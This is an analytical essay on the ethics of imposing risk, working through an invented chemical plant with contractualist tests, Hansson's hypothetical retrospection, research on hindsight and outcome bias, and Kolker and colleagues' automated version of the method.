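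It is less persuasive for the plant, because a neighbour who dies can't receive anything afterwards, so the yearly cheque is the only payment she can spend herself. A parent might still prefer a promise of €5 million to her children if she dies, which would cost the managers the same €250 a year on average. The managers could let each neighbour choose between the two.

### The tests applied to the plant

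In the following table, all the citizens share the cost of the payments and the filter equally. Contractualism appears twice because its two versions give different results.

| | No filter, no payment | No filter, €250 to each neighbour | Filter, €25 to each neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly result for each neighbour | −€230 | €19.50 | €16.95 |
| Yearly result for each other citizen | €20 | €19.50 | €16.95 |
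| Expected deaths in forty years | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Payment for the risk | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Sufficient reasons | Fails | Probably fails | Probably passes |
| Ex ante contractualism | Fails | Passes | Passes, but nobody could insist on the filter |
| Ex post contractualism | Fails | Fails | Depends on how many plants count together |
| Reciprocal benefit | Fails | Passes on advantage, but the neighbours need a say | Passes on advantage, but the neighbours need a say |

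Managers who pass the payment test have paid what they owe, but on McCarthy's view the plant's benefits must also be large enough to justify infringing the neighbours' rights.

All the tests reject the unfiltered plant without payment, but they differ on whether payment can replace the filter. Financially, everyone is €2.55 a year better off with cheques and no filter than with the filter, although the filter would prevent between three and four deaths in forty years. A contractualist who dislikes this result could use a principle that Endörfer takes from Yunmeng Cai, that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. The filtered plant still gives each citizen almost €17 a year, which is arguably similar enough to €20.

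The ex post verdicts depend on when somebody's death counts as foreseeable. Endörfer suggests that a harm is foreseeable when each of *n* people has roughly a 1 in *n* chance of suffering it, and also says that the probability of at least one victim must be near one. These conditions are not equivalent, because if the risks are independent, the first gives only about a 63% chance that at least one person suffers the harm. The unfiltered plant has about that chance of causing a death within ten years, and a 98% chance within forty. With the filter, the chance of any death in forty years is about 33%, so an ex post contractualist could discount the neighbours' complaints and permit the plant.

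But if a principle covers a hundred such plants, all with filters, about forty people will die in forty years. The ex post view would then seem to forbid all the plants unless closing them would cause more deaths or comparable harms. Endörfer accepts that the view is demanding, and suggests that perhaps planes shouldn't fly over residential areas if falling debris is likely to kill someone. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. The verdict on the plant would then depend on the weight given to each.

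### Payment without agreement, and harms that nobody can repay

If the managers simply send the cheques, they have forced the neighbours to sell their safety at a price the neighbours didn't set. As with the thirteen plants, a neighbour could still lose if she valued her safety more highly than the managers assume. Here she would lose if she valued it at more than €269.50 a year, which is the cheque plus her share of the benefit minus her 50 cents.

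Fried describes a similar problem with a toxic waste dump beside a poor town she calls Poorville. Land there is cheap, so the site may be the best by the usual calculations. Society could force Poorville to take the dump and compensate the town, treat the dump as one of many risks that even out over people's lives, or give the town a veto or at least extra influence. Fried guesses that most contractualists would reject forcing the dump on the town, even with compensation, when the danger to health is serious. They might prefer a veto, but giving one to every such town would bring back the stalemate.

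Compensation also can't make all conduct acceptable. Endörfer imagines a man who aims a revolver with five bullets in its six chambers at people's legs, pulls the trigger, and fully compensates anyone he hits. This is obviously wrong, and contractualists can explain why, because people can reject conduct that is unfair or threatens their autonomy even if they would be compensated. The managers are not like the gunman, but the neighbours would have a similar complaint if the managers chose the site because its residents were too poor to resist.

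So the money isn't enough by itself, but that doesn't mean every neighbour must agree. McCarthy holds that people who are about to infringe a right should normally ask for consent, even when they may go ahead without it. They needn't ask if doing so would be too difficult, as it often is when they don't know who is at risk or there are very many people to ask. This exception doesn't apply to the managers, because they know where all 2,000 neighbours live.

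The managers could also give each neighbour a way to refuse the risk without closing the plant, by offering to buy her house for what it would be worth without the plant. If a hundred households accepted €200,000 each, this would cost €20 million, one year's total benefit. The neighbours who stayed would have had a real alternative, so the managers could more plausibly claim that these neighbours had accepted the risk.

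Some harms are too large for anyone to repay. Suppose the plant could explode and kill 1,000 people, and the company owns €50 million. At €5 million a death, it would owe €5 billion, so if it promised to compensate the victims' families, it could pay only 1% of what it owed. Endörfer thinks an ex post contractualist will tend to forbid a practice when compensation is this expensive, because the people who have to pay can reasonably object as well. Insurance could make the promise more credible only if the insurer could afford the whole sum.

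Paying beforehand has the opposite fault, because it makes the disaster look cheap. If the yearly chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000, each of the 1,000 people bears €50 of expected harm a year, and compensating them all costs the company €50,000 a year. The company could easily afford this until the explosion, but then it could do nothing for the survivors.

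## Hypothetical retrospection step by step

Suppose the plant explodes and kills 1,000 people. The managers could truthfully say that they had expected an explosion only once in 100,000 years, that everyone nearby had received a payment for the risk in advance, and that running the plant had been a good decision on balance. But Hansson (2007) observes in *Hypothetical Retrospection* that companies responsible for an accident seldom defend it as an acceptable part of maximizing total utility. They usually either admit that they should have done more or claim that someone else was responsible. Accident investigation boards don't bring up total utility either. Their job is to find out what happened, why, and how to avoid a similar event.

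Hansson concludes that expected utility maximization is unstable in practice, because people who rely on it before an accident abandon it afterwards. He advises risk managers to "make a decision that you can defend also if an accident happens." Companies may keep quiet about their calculations after an accident because of lawyers and grieving families, so their silence doesn't show that the calculations were wrong. But managers who couldn't repeat their reasons to the victims' families have some cause to reconsider those reasons before they act.

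### Why predicted regret is not enough

Hypothetical retrospection builds on the ordinary advice to consider how one will later judge a decision. A man who is about to drink too much, for example, may stop because he can foresee how he will judge the decision in the morning. When the future is uncertain, he has to consider several possible outcomes. A *branch* is one possible course of events after a choice, and a *viewpoint* is a moment in a branch from which someone looks back at the choice. The aim is to choose so that, whichever branch occurs, nobody looking back could conclude that the choice was morally wrong.

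People usually give this advice in terms of regret ("you'll regret it"), but predicted regret is a poor guide. In Hansson's example, you decline to invest your savings in a high-risk company, and half a year later it has made its shareholders rich. You may regret this and still think you decided correctly, given what you knew. Hansson cites a distinction between *outcome regret*, which is about how things turned out, and *decision regret*, which requires that you had a reason to choose differently at the time. Only decision regret matters in hypothetical retrospection. If you had put all your savings into the company and lost them, you would probably feel both, since you could have seen the danger beforehand.

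Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) turned the method into a computer program in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*. They use the term *negative retrospection* instead of "regret" because people also regret things they didn't do or couldn't have known were wrong.

### The procedure

In order, the steps are:

1. List the alternatives.
2. For each one, search for the branches in which it would be hardest to defend.
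3. Set the viewpoints late enough to compare all the alternatives in the same respects.
4. From each viewpoint, judge the decision by your present values and by the information available when you decide.
5. In making that judgement, allow arguments that refer to the other branches.
6. Choose an alternative that is acceptable from every viewpoint. If there isn't one, choose the alternative whose worst degree of unacceptability is lowest.

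The list of alternatives matters because the method involves comparing each option with the others. If managers run the plant without a filter and leave the filter off the list, they will miss the strongest criticism of their decision, which is that they could have run the plant with one.

People who favour an option tend to imagine it going as planned, so Hansson tells them to search for the branches in which their choice would be hardest to defend, much as they would if they were trying to refute a theory. According to Kolker and colleagues, Hansson sees no reason to exclude branches that differ only in what the decision-maker later does, since people can't fully control their future actions. Managers who promise to install a filter should therefore consider a branch in which the company runs short of money and stops maintaining it.

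A decision-maker cannot follow every branch indefinitely, but Hansson thinks she will usually have reason to stop, because the effects of choosing one option over another become more uncertain the further ahead she looks, and the differences in value between branches tend to shrink. This reasoning is weaker for a pollutant that stays in the soil, since its effects on later residents may be quite predictable. If she will be dead by the time those effects occur, she can imagine someone with her moral standards judging the decision.

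The viewpoint must also not come too early. Hansson compares a payment of €10,000 in a month with a lottery ticket that has a 50% chance of winning €30,000 in a year and otherwise wins nothing. After one month, the comparison is uneven because the payment has arrived but the lottery is still undecided. After a year, everything relevant is known in every branch. For the plant, a viewpoint one month ahead would include the first bill for the filter but almost none of its effect on the neighbours' health.

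The judgement covers everything that has happened up to the viewpoint, not only the state of affairs at the end. If the managers lied to the neighbours in the third year, the lie counts even if everyone is healthy in the tenth. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that their program simplifies the method by evaluating each branch only from its endpoint. An endpoint can still include a record of earlier wrongs, but looking back only from there may miss how a decision would have appeared halfway through.

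The decision-maker uses the values he has now. A manager may suspect that ten more years in the industry will make him indifferent to the neighbours, but that gives him no reason to be indifferent today. John Rawls held that a rational person should act so that he need never blame himself, however things turn out, and Bernard Williams criticised him for neglecting changes in people's preferences. Hansson responds by keeping moral values fixed, though he thinks it is often reasonable to allow for expected changes in personal preferences. A woman who enjoys living above a nightclub at thirty can sensibly consider that she may want quiet at seventy.

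The evaluation also uses only what the decision-maker knew at the time of the decision. The relevant thought is "given what I knew then, I should have done something else". If later knowledge were included, every lost bet would count as a mistake.

Since the decision-maker doesn't know which branch will happen, she can use the other branches to defend her choice. Hansson imagines a factory owner who puts an expensive fire alarm in a building he will use only temporarily. The alarm never goes off, but he can still defend buying it because it would have saved lives in other branches. Now suppose there is a fire, and he regrets not buying a much more expensive and highly effective sprinkler system. He may still have decided correctly if a fire was much less probable than no fire and paying for sprinklers would have made other investments impossible. The sprinkler defence is easier to abuse than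 the alarm defence, because it depends on how improbable the fire was and what the other investments were. It fails, for example, if the owner spent the money on a new car.

Kolker and colleagues use an example from Hansson's 2013 book, in which you can either take an apple or toss a coin and win a holiday in Hawaii if it lands heads. If you toss the coin and lose, you get nothing, but you can defend the choice because you had an even chance of something far better than an apple. If you take the apple, you have no comparable defence for giving up that chance. So you should toss the coin, even though it leads to the worst outcome half the time.

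### When nothing is acceptable from every viewpoint

Some decisions have no option that is defensible in every branch. After a serious accident, people almost always learn something and conclude that somebody should have acted differently. Making the accident branch fully acceptable might have required precautions too expensive and cumbersome to be acceptable in the much more probable branches without an accident. Hansson treats this as a kind of moral dilemma, in which he thinks people can still choose the least bad option.

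He states the rule in a footnote, while calling it somewhat overexact. Let $f(a,v)$ be the degree to which alternative $a$ violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint $v$, where 0 means that it doesn't violate them at all. A dilemma exists if every alternative has a degree above 0 from at least one viewpoint. The decision-maker should then choose an alternative $a$ such that, for every alternative $a'$,

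$$\max_{v} f(a,v) \leq \max_{v} f(a',v),$$

where the maximum for each alternative covers the viewpoints that could follow from choosing it. In words, she finds the highest degree that each option reaches in any branch, and chooses the option for which this figure is lowest.

The rule needs less precise numbers than expected utility does, because only the order of the degrees matters. Replacing 1, 2 and 7 with 1, 20 and 700 would not change the choice. But she still has to compare very different wrongs, such as a death in one branch and a ruined business in another.

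### The plant case

The managers can run the plant without a filter, run it with one or close it. Let the viewpoint be ten years ahead, and suppose that the only difference that matters between branches is whether the plant has killed a neighbour. The degrees in this table are stipulations, and the percentages show how likely each branch is if deaths are independent:

| Alternative | The plant has killed a neighbour | The plant has killed nobody | Worst degree |
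|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run without a filter | 7 (63%) | 2 (37%) | 7 |
| Run with a filter | 2 (10%) | 1 (90%) | 2 |
| Close | Cannot happen | 4 (100%) | 4 |

If the plant has no filter and a neighbour dies, the managers have to explain themselves to her family. They can point to the branches in which nobody died, but those were less likely. Unlike the owner who did without sprinklers, they can't argue that the precaution would have made more important things impossible, because the filter would have cost each citizen only €3 a year. If nobody dies, they have been lucky, but they still exposed 2,000 people to a danger they could have cut by nine-tenths. The gap between 7 and 2 can be challenged, since the managers knew the same things in both branches.

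If the managers install the filter, they can tell the family that they reduced the risk tenfold at considerable expense. Even if nobody dies, a degree of 1 remains, because the neighbours have borne a risk mainly for other people's benefit. If the managers close the plant, they have to explain to a million citizens why they gave up €200 million in benefits over ten years. They could cite the lives saved, but the filter would have prevented nine-tenths of the expected deaths for €30 million.

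Every option violates some moral requirement in at least one branch, so this is a dilemma. Hansson's rule selects the filter because its score of 2 is lower than the other options' scores of 4 and 7. The filter was not the best option in the cost-benefit analysis, but both methods rank it above closing the plant. If the managers had considered only closing the plant or running it unfiltered, Hansson's rule would have required closing it.

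The filtered plant's advantage over the unfiltered one doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. A death is surely harder to defend when the managers did nothing to prevent it, so if a death is the worst that can happen under both options, the filter must be the better option. Its advantage over closure is less secure, because the managers would have to close the plant if a death at the filtered plant were scored 5.

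An opponent of the filter could also object that its hardest branch is one in which people die because the money was not spent on other safety measures that could have saved more lives. If the money would otherwise have gone to a hospital, the managers might find it harder to face the families of patients who died for lack of treatment than to face the plant's neighbours. A serious search for the hardest branch therefore has to include people who lose when others are made safer. The low degrees for the filter rest on the assumption that each citizen would otherwise have kept the €3.

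The formula only compares the degrees, which people must set using moral judgement, as Hansson accepts. He offers a framework for moral argument, not a complete moral theory, and compares its role to that of the imagined agreement in Rawls's theory. But he applies his framework directly to the decision at hand and asks people to imagine situations that could really occur.

Hansson thinks that picturing these situations leads people towards the right against risk and the idea of reciprocal benefit. Someone who imagines the accident has to imagine who exposed whom to the risk and who gained by it, which a sum of risks and benefits leaves out. She also has to compare courses of action that society could really adopt. Letting only one person drive in a town isn't one of them, so a driver has to consider the risks and benefits of traffic together.

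Hansson suggests that the method may also help people agree. In his experience, people argue more after an accident about who should have acted than about what they should have done. If imagining an accident has some of the same effect, they might agree on a precaution in time to take it. Hansson admits that he has no data on this, and parties who expect to share the blame may have reasons to disagree from the start.

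### How probabilities enter

The rule resembles maximin, but maximin gives no reason to install the filter if the worst outcome is a neighbour's death, which can happen with or without it. Hansson's degrees measure how wrong the decision was, given the probabilities known at the time, rather than how bad the outcome is. A neighbour's death is equally bad either way, but the decision that led to it is easier to defend if the plant had a filter.

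For the same reason, the method doesn't require protection against every danger. If a meteorite hits the plant and releases its chemicals, neighbours may die. Managers who did not build a meteorite-proof roof can answer that the impact was extraordinarily improbable and that the roof would have been very expensive, so their degree in that branch may well be 0.

If a precaution helps in only one branch, Hansson counts the probability of that branch as an argument for the precaution and the branch's improbability as an argument against it. The comparison needn't be numerical. When there are many events and the estimates are good, as with seat belts, expected totals can be a strong argument. But Hansson doesn't assign an exact probability to every possible event or use probabilities as weights in every decision.

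Kolker and colleagues give probability a larger role in dilemmas. In their program, a branch is unacceptable if it breaks a moral principle that some branch of another option respects, unless the chosen option was less likely than the other to break that principle. If no option is acceptable in every branch, the program selects the one most likely to lead to an acceptable branch.

The plant example uses two principles. The managers shouldn't kill neighbours, and they shouldn't deprive the citizens of the plant's benefits. Closing the plant is certain to break the second principle, so it has no acceptable branch. A death is unacceptable with or without the filter, because closing the plant would have avoided it. The branches without a death are acceptable, and their total probability is 90% with the filter and 37% without it. The program therefore selects the filter too.

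The two rules can disagree. Suppose one option is faultless except for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that nobody could defend, while another breaks a minor promise in every branch. The program would choose the risky option, since 99.9% of that option's branches, weighted by probability, are acceptable. Hansson's rule would choose the broken promise. His rule seems better here, because the program treats a minor wrong and a grave one alike once each makes a branch unacceptable. Hansson's rule also doesn't make people sacrifice everything to avoid remote dangers, because a disaster's remoteness can make the decision to risk it easier to defend.

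A probability estimate can be wrong, and an accident may be the first sign of this. The American reactor-safety study of 1975 predicted core damage once in 20,000 reactor-years. Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, counts ten such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 1,500, about thirteen times the predicted rate. Somebody who looks back from one of these accidents can't blame the people who approved the reactor for not knowing the later record, but she can ask whether the evidence they had justified so much confidence in the prediction.

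The plant's managers can ask themselves the same question beforehand by imagining that at least three neighbours die in the first year. If the estimate of 0.1 expected deaths is right, the chance of this is only about 1 in 6,500, so most people would suspect that the estimate was wrong and want to know where it came from. Managers who took it from a supplier's brochure would have much more trouble defending it than managers who had paid for careful measurements.

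### Uncertainty and moral leeway

Hansson argues that uncertainty about a decision's effects tends to widen the range of permissible choices. He calls this *uncertainty transduction*, because uncertainty about the facts becomes freedom in the moral judgement. He allows that uncertainty can also have other moral effects.

In his first example, a man is buying his wife a theatre ticket for her birthday and is choosing between two plays. If he knows which one she would prefer, he will probably feel obliged to choose it. If he has only a vague idea of her preference, he may feel free to pick the play he likes better.

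This is convincing, but a defender of expected utility can explain it too. The less the man knows about his wife's taste, the less she can expect to gain if he follows his best guess, and eventually his own preference outweighs that gain. The case therefore doesn't show that uncertainty matters morally beyond its effect on the expected benefits.

Hansson's medical example is a better test. An expert committee estimates that drug A has a 70% probability of curing a patient and drug B an 80% probability, and the drugs don't differ in any other relevant way. If these estimates are well founded and apply to this patient, the physician is arguably required to prescribe B. Hansson thinks the physician has a much better claim to choose freely between the drugs if the estimates are uncertain, even when the uncertainty gives no reason to raise or lower either estimate.

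He leaves it to the reader to work through the example in retrospect. Suppose the physician prescribes A and the patient isn't cured. If the estimates come from trials with thousands of patients, she has to admit she knew that B would probably have cured ten more patients in every hundred, and she has no reason to offer for choosing A anyway. If they come from two trials with twenty patients each, in which A cured fourteen and B cured sixteen, her choice is much easier to defend, because a difference of two patients could easily have been due to chance.

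Here Hansson does depart from expected utility. If 70% and 80% are still the best available estimates, a physician who maximizes expected utility must prescribe B, however weak the evidence is. If she has no reason to prefer A, it is hard to see why she should prescribe it. The patient would presumably want the drug with the better record, even if it is only slightly better. Letting her choose A is more plausible when she has some reason of her own, such as long experience with its dosage, that solid evidence for B would outweigh.

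The ethics of clinical trials gives Hansson some support. Physicians in a trial assign patients at random to the new treatment or the established one. On an influential view, this is permissible because nobody yet knows which treatment is better. Once the results clearly favour one treatment, the physicians may no longer assign patients at random.

The principle is more dangerous when the decision-maker profits from the uncertainty. Suppose the managers don't know whether their emissions are harmless or kill a neighbour every ten years. If ignorance simply widened their choices, they would have a reason never to measure them. But hypothetical retrospection would require them to defend the decision not to measure as well as the decision to run the plant. The physician with two small trials has used all the available evidence, whereas managers who could have bought a monitoring station for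 €20,000 could have gathered more.

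## Where hypothetical retrospection goes wrong

Managers who use hypothetical retrospection judge today's decision from an imagined future, but they gain no new information or values by doing so. It seems they could judge the options directly. Hansson replies to this objection that imagined hindsight makes moral thinking more serious and concrete, and can therefore change its result. He compares the effect to that of considering a decision from the position of someone else it concerns. He adds that many severe accidents resulted from careless acts that looked indefensible once the accident had happened.

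### Whether looking back adds anything

The objection is sharper when applied to the formula, which assigns each option a degree of wrongness from each viewpoint. If the managers judge only by what they knew when they decided, and two branches differ only by luck, an option should get the same degree in both, so distinguishing the branches makes no difference to the formula's result. If the degree changes with luck, the outcome has influenced the verdict on the decision, which Hansson's rule about information should prevent.

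The scores for the plant have this fault. Running it without a filter scored 7 if a neighbour had died and 2 if nobody had, though the managers knew the same things in both branches. Correcting the fault by using one set of scores throughout doesn't change the choice. The accident scores are 7 without the filter, 2 with it and 4 for closure, and the other scores are 2, 1 and 4 in the same order. The filter has the lowest score in both sets, but the managers would also have chosen it without imagining any branches.

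Branches can differ by more than luck. If the managers lie to the neighbours in one branch and tell the truth in another, the scores can fairly differ. When only chance separates the branches, however, Hansson has to give a psychological reply, that looking back may help people notice reasons they already had.

This is plausible, but Hansson cites no experiment that compares people who look back in imagination with people who simply weigh the options. A footnote in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) mentions five experiments in which changing when a possible outcome was set did not affect how likely people thought it was. So moving an imagined accident into the past may not change people's estimates, which is reassuring, but this isn't evidence of a benefit. The experiments measured only perceived likelihood, and people might still take the accident more seriously.

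Managers can check whether hypothetical retrospection adds anything by writing down their options, their choice and their reasons before they begin. If the exercise changes what they wrote, for example because they notice that they had left the filter off the list, it has added something. Otherwise, it has added nothing in that case.

### Whether people can judge a past decision fairly

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. *Hindsight bias*, an online essay, describes a well-known experiment on it. Students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas that could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. The experimenters told each of four groups that a different one of these outcomes had occurred, and told a fifth group nothing about the outcome. All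 the students then said what probabilities they would have given the four outcomes beforehand.

Fischhoff found that hearing of an outcome made people think it had been more likely, even when the report was false. They were largely unaware of this influence. In two further experiments, people who had heard the outcome overestimated how much they would have known without hearing it, and how much others knew who hadn't heard it. Someone who investigates an accident likewise has to judge what the managers knew before it happened.

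Fischhoff's experiment is famous, but attempts to repeat it have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded with 890 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.60, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed, and the 2025 study concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly.

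Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff, in which people read about scientific studies and judged how likely a result was to occur again. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication with 608 participants and an average effect of 0.40. Knowing a result can therefore affect judgements about the future too. It is unclear whether the bias would affect a manager who only imagines an explosion, because nobody has told him that it happened.

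A decision-maker shows hindsight bias if he gives an explosion a higher probability when looking back from the branch where it happens than from the others. The remedy is to write down the probabilities and the evidence for them before looking back, and to use the same figures in every branch. Looking back from the accident branch, he may still criticise an estimate, but only with evidence he could have had when he decided. A written record also helps after a real accident. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who don't notice how much an event has taught them also underestimate how much they still have to learn.

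*Outcome bias* is a different fault, in which a person keeps the probabilities fixed but still thinks worse of a decision because it turned out badly. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students judged other people's medical decisions and gambles. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so a bad result was no sign that she had overlooked something. In the first experiment, 20 participants rated 15 medical cases and gave the same decisions higher ratings after a success than after a failure.

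Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated that experiment with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Each participant read about a man of 55 with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Participants read different versions, in which either the man or his physician chose the operation and it either succeeded or failed. On these figures the decision was good, since the man could expect about 13.8 more years with the operation (0.92 × 15) and 10 without it.

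Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Those who read that the operation had succeeded gave higher ratings than those who read that it had failed, with effects between 0.77 and 1.1. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.1 means the average participant in the success group rated the decision higher than about 86% of the failure group did. Even among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the effect was 0.64, though that estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.21 to 1.08).

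The effects in the original experiment were smaller, between 0.21 and 0.53. Each participant in that experiment saw both the successes and the failures, and some remembered the score they had given the matching case and repeated it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies differ in other ways, including how the effects were calculated. But it supports comparing the branches side by side and explaining any difference between their scores, as a careful user of hypothetical retrospection would.

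People who judge a real accident can't compare the possible outcomes side by side. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, by Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, discusses Hsee and Zhang's argument that people usually compare options directly when they choose, but find this harder when they live with only one of them. A dead neighbour's family lives with only one outcome, so a decision that the managers could defend fairly in advance may still look terrible to the family.

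This weakens Hansson's argument from the fact that companies don't talk about expected utility after an accident. If people judge good decisions more harshly when they end badly, companies may stay silent partly because of this outcome bias and not because the calculations were faulty. For the same reason, hypothetical retrospection can't guarantee that people will accept a decision after an accident, even when they ought to.

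### Whether it is an older rule in disguise

Hansson's rule can look like a new name for maximin because it compares the worst degree of each option. It also resembles *minimax regret*, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret here is the difference between what it yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. Bonanno's *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* treats minimax regret as a rule for decisions under complete ignorance.

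The plant example shows that the rules differ. The table below gives one year's results in millions of euros, counting a death as a loss of €5 million. The first results column covers the case in which the unfiltered plant would kill one neighbour and the filter would prevent that death.

| Option | Filter would prevent a death | No death to prevent | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
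| Run without a filter | 15 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| Run with a filter | 17 | 17 | 17 | 3 |
| Close | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Running the plant without the filter falls 2 short of the best result, 17, if the filter would prevent a death. Running it with the filter falls 3 short of the best result, 20, if there is no death to prevent. Minimax regret therefore favours running the plant without a filter. Hypothetical retrospection favoured the filter, and so does maximin, because 17 is the best of the worst results. Minimax regret would also favour the filter if a death counted as more than €6 million.

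Maximin favours the filter only because the table omits deaths that would happen even with it. With those deaths included, the unfiltered plant yields 15 and the filtered one only 12, so maximin would reject the filter, though hypothetical retrospection still favours it.

Hansson's sprinkler example separates his method from maximin more clearly. Suppose that sprinklers cost €1 million and would prevent €5 million of losses in a fire. Maximin favours buying them, because the worst outcome is a loss of €1 million with sprinklers and €5 million without. Minimax regret does too, because the largest regret is €1 million with sprinklers and €4 million without. Both rules give the same verdict whether the chance of a fire is 1 in 3 or 1 in 3 million. In Hansson's method the chance matters, because the owner could hardly justify doing without sprinklers at 1 in 3, but at 1 in 3 million he could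 say that he had better uses for the money.

Bonanno also extends minimax regret to cases in which the decision-maker never learns what the circumstances were. The plant's managers would be in this position if they bought the filter, because they couldn't tell from a year without deaths whether it had saved anybody. Hypothetical retrospection already covers such cases, since the managers judge their choice by what they knew when they made it.

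### Where the scores come from

If low probability and high cost excuse the owner for not installing sprinklers, the managers can offer the same defence for not installing a filter. The filter would cost €3 million a year and prevent expected harm worth €450,000. Accepting this defence gives the unfiltered plant a low score in every branch, and Hansson's rule then permits it.

To reject the unfiltered plant, we have to argue that the neighbours bear the risk mainly for other people's benefit, and that €3 per citizen is a small price for protecting them. Those reasons come from the right against risk and the idea of a fair exchange. Hansson expects people who look back from an accident to notice them. But an analyst who cares only about totals could look back from every branch and still score the unfiltered plant 1, the wasteful filter 3 and closure 9.

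The method also relies on the decision-maker's present values, so a callous manager can pass his own test. Asking what most people would tolerate doesn't solve this because, as Hansson argues, their willingness to accept a risk doesn't entitle anyone to impose it on someone who is unwilling.

When two people agree about the branches and the probabilities but choose different options, further retrospection won't help them. They need to argue about the scores. Whoever gives a score should explain it, including who bears the risk and who gains from it. The neighbours should also score the options themselves. If they give the unfiltered plant a 7 and the managers give it a 2, everyone can at least see where they disagree.

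### Convenient branches

Hansson tells people to search for the branches in which an option is hardest to defend so that they don't imagine only success. This helps less when someone searches unevenly. Adding a branch can make an option's worst case harder to defend but never easier, so a person can defeat almost any option by searching more thoroughly for its failures than for those of its rivals.

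Suppose the company doesn't want to buy the filter. Its staff describe a branch in which a fitter falls from the chimney during installation, and they give the filter a score of 8 there. They describe another in which closing the plant bankrupts half the town, and they raise closure's score from 4 to 8. The unfiltered plant now wins because its score of 7 is the lowest. But nobody has looked as carefully for branches in which the unfiltered plant kills several neighbours in one year, or kills a child whose parents had begged the managers to install a filter.

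An official should be suspicious if one option has twenty detailed disaster scenarios and another has two. She could ask an opponent of each option to propose the branch in which it would be hardest to defend, and require the same details about every branch, including who dies, who pays and what the managers do afterwards.

It is also unclear how improbable a branch must be before one can leave it out. Kolker and colleagues describe Hansson's search as one for the most probable developments that are hardest to defend, but in 2007 Hansson referred only to the difficulty of defending them. If the plant has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of exploding, a search for probable branches could miss the explosion, while a search with no limit would have to cover endless remote possibilities, such as meteorite strikes. It seems better to keep a remote disaster on the list and take its low probability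 into account in the score, because the managers then have to give their reason for discounting it.

### Safety and blame

Hansson's advice to make decisions that one could defend after an accident can easily become advice to avoid blame. These lead to different choices in the case of the heart patient. If his physician operates, he has an 8% chance of dying from the operation, and people may blame her if he does. If she doesn't, he will probably die of his disease at about 65, and few people will think she caused his death. A physician who expects outcome bias therefore has a selfish reason to advise against the operation, even though it would give him almost four more years on average. Aiyer and colleagues found that the outcome also affected how responsible participants thought the decision-maker was.

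The plant's managers could protect themselves in similar ways. They could commission a long report from a consultant or follow an industry standard that they know to be weak. They could build a taller chimney, so that nobody could connect a death with the plant. All this might help them in court without preventing any deaths.

These tactics misuse the method, because the managers should be judging whether their decision was wrong, not whether anybody could prove it. They can check their reasoning by supposing that every fact will become public but nobody will punish them. A report they bought only to show to a judge would then not be part of a good defence, unlike one that gave them new information about the emissions. They should also include branches in which the harm can't be traced or somebody suffers because they were too cautious.

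### The automated version

Kolker and colleagues wanted a method that would let a machine use several moral theories and account for uncertainty. For each branch of an option, their program constructs an argument that the option was acceptable, given the starting situation and the probability of that branch. The argument fails if, on some principle, a branch of another option does better and that other option also had better prospects.

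The test case was an invented university library with an automated recommendation system. A student starts revising the night before a test. The system has data showing that all the other students have borrowed the same book, and it must either recommend the book or ignore it. Recommending it uses the other students' data without their agreement. If the system recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student will use it and a 5% chance that the others will find out their data was used. The student has a 70% chance of passing with the book and 30% without it, so a recommendation raises the overall chance of passing to 54%.

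Kolker and colleagues ran the case with five sets of moral considerations:

| Moral considerations | Program's choice |
|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, and discovery by the others −1 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, and discovery −5 | Ignore |
| Discovery is immeasurably more important than passing | Ignore |
| Passing is worth 1, and a rule forbids misusing data | Ignore |

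The third result is close. Recommending the book has an expected value of 0.54 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.29, against 0.30 for ignoring it. If discovery had been scored −4.7 instead of −5, the program would have recommended the book. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that such values are subjective and hard to set, so automating the method doesn't solve the problem of where the scores come from.

In the fifth test, no option is acceptable in every branch. Every recommendation breaks the rule about data, so all the arguments for recommending the book fail. Ignoring the book is acceptable only if the student passes anyway, which has a probability of 30%. The program selects this option because its 30% probability of being acceptable is higher than the 0% for recommending the book.

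The redundancy objection is hard to answer when the program uses a single utilitarian scale. No argument against the option with the highest expected utility succeeds, because no other option had better prospects. Any option with a lower expected utility has at least one branch that is worse than some branch of the best option, so at least one argument against it succeeds. The program therefore always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. For the plant, it would compare €19.5 million a year without the filter to €16.95 million with it, and leave the filter out. It chose the filter earlier only because it had two principles to apply.

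The method makes more difference when a user combines theories, but Kolker and colleagues warn that combining incompatible theories can produce the "worst of both worlds". They also point out a fault in their way of ranking some goods immeasurably above others, as in the fourth test. If a holiday in Hawaii ranks above apples in this way, the program would choose a minute chance of the holiday over a lifetime's supply of apples.

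The library case shows that the program runs and that its choices respond to the moral considerations a user enters. It doesn't show that those choices are good, or that people would find the arguments convincing, since Kolker and colleagues didn't compare them with human judgements. They also supplied all the branches by hand, so the program would miss an awkward future only if they had left it out.

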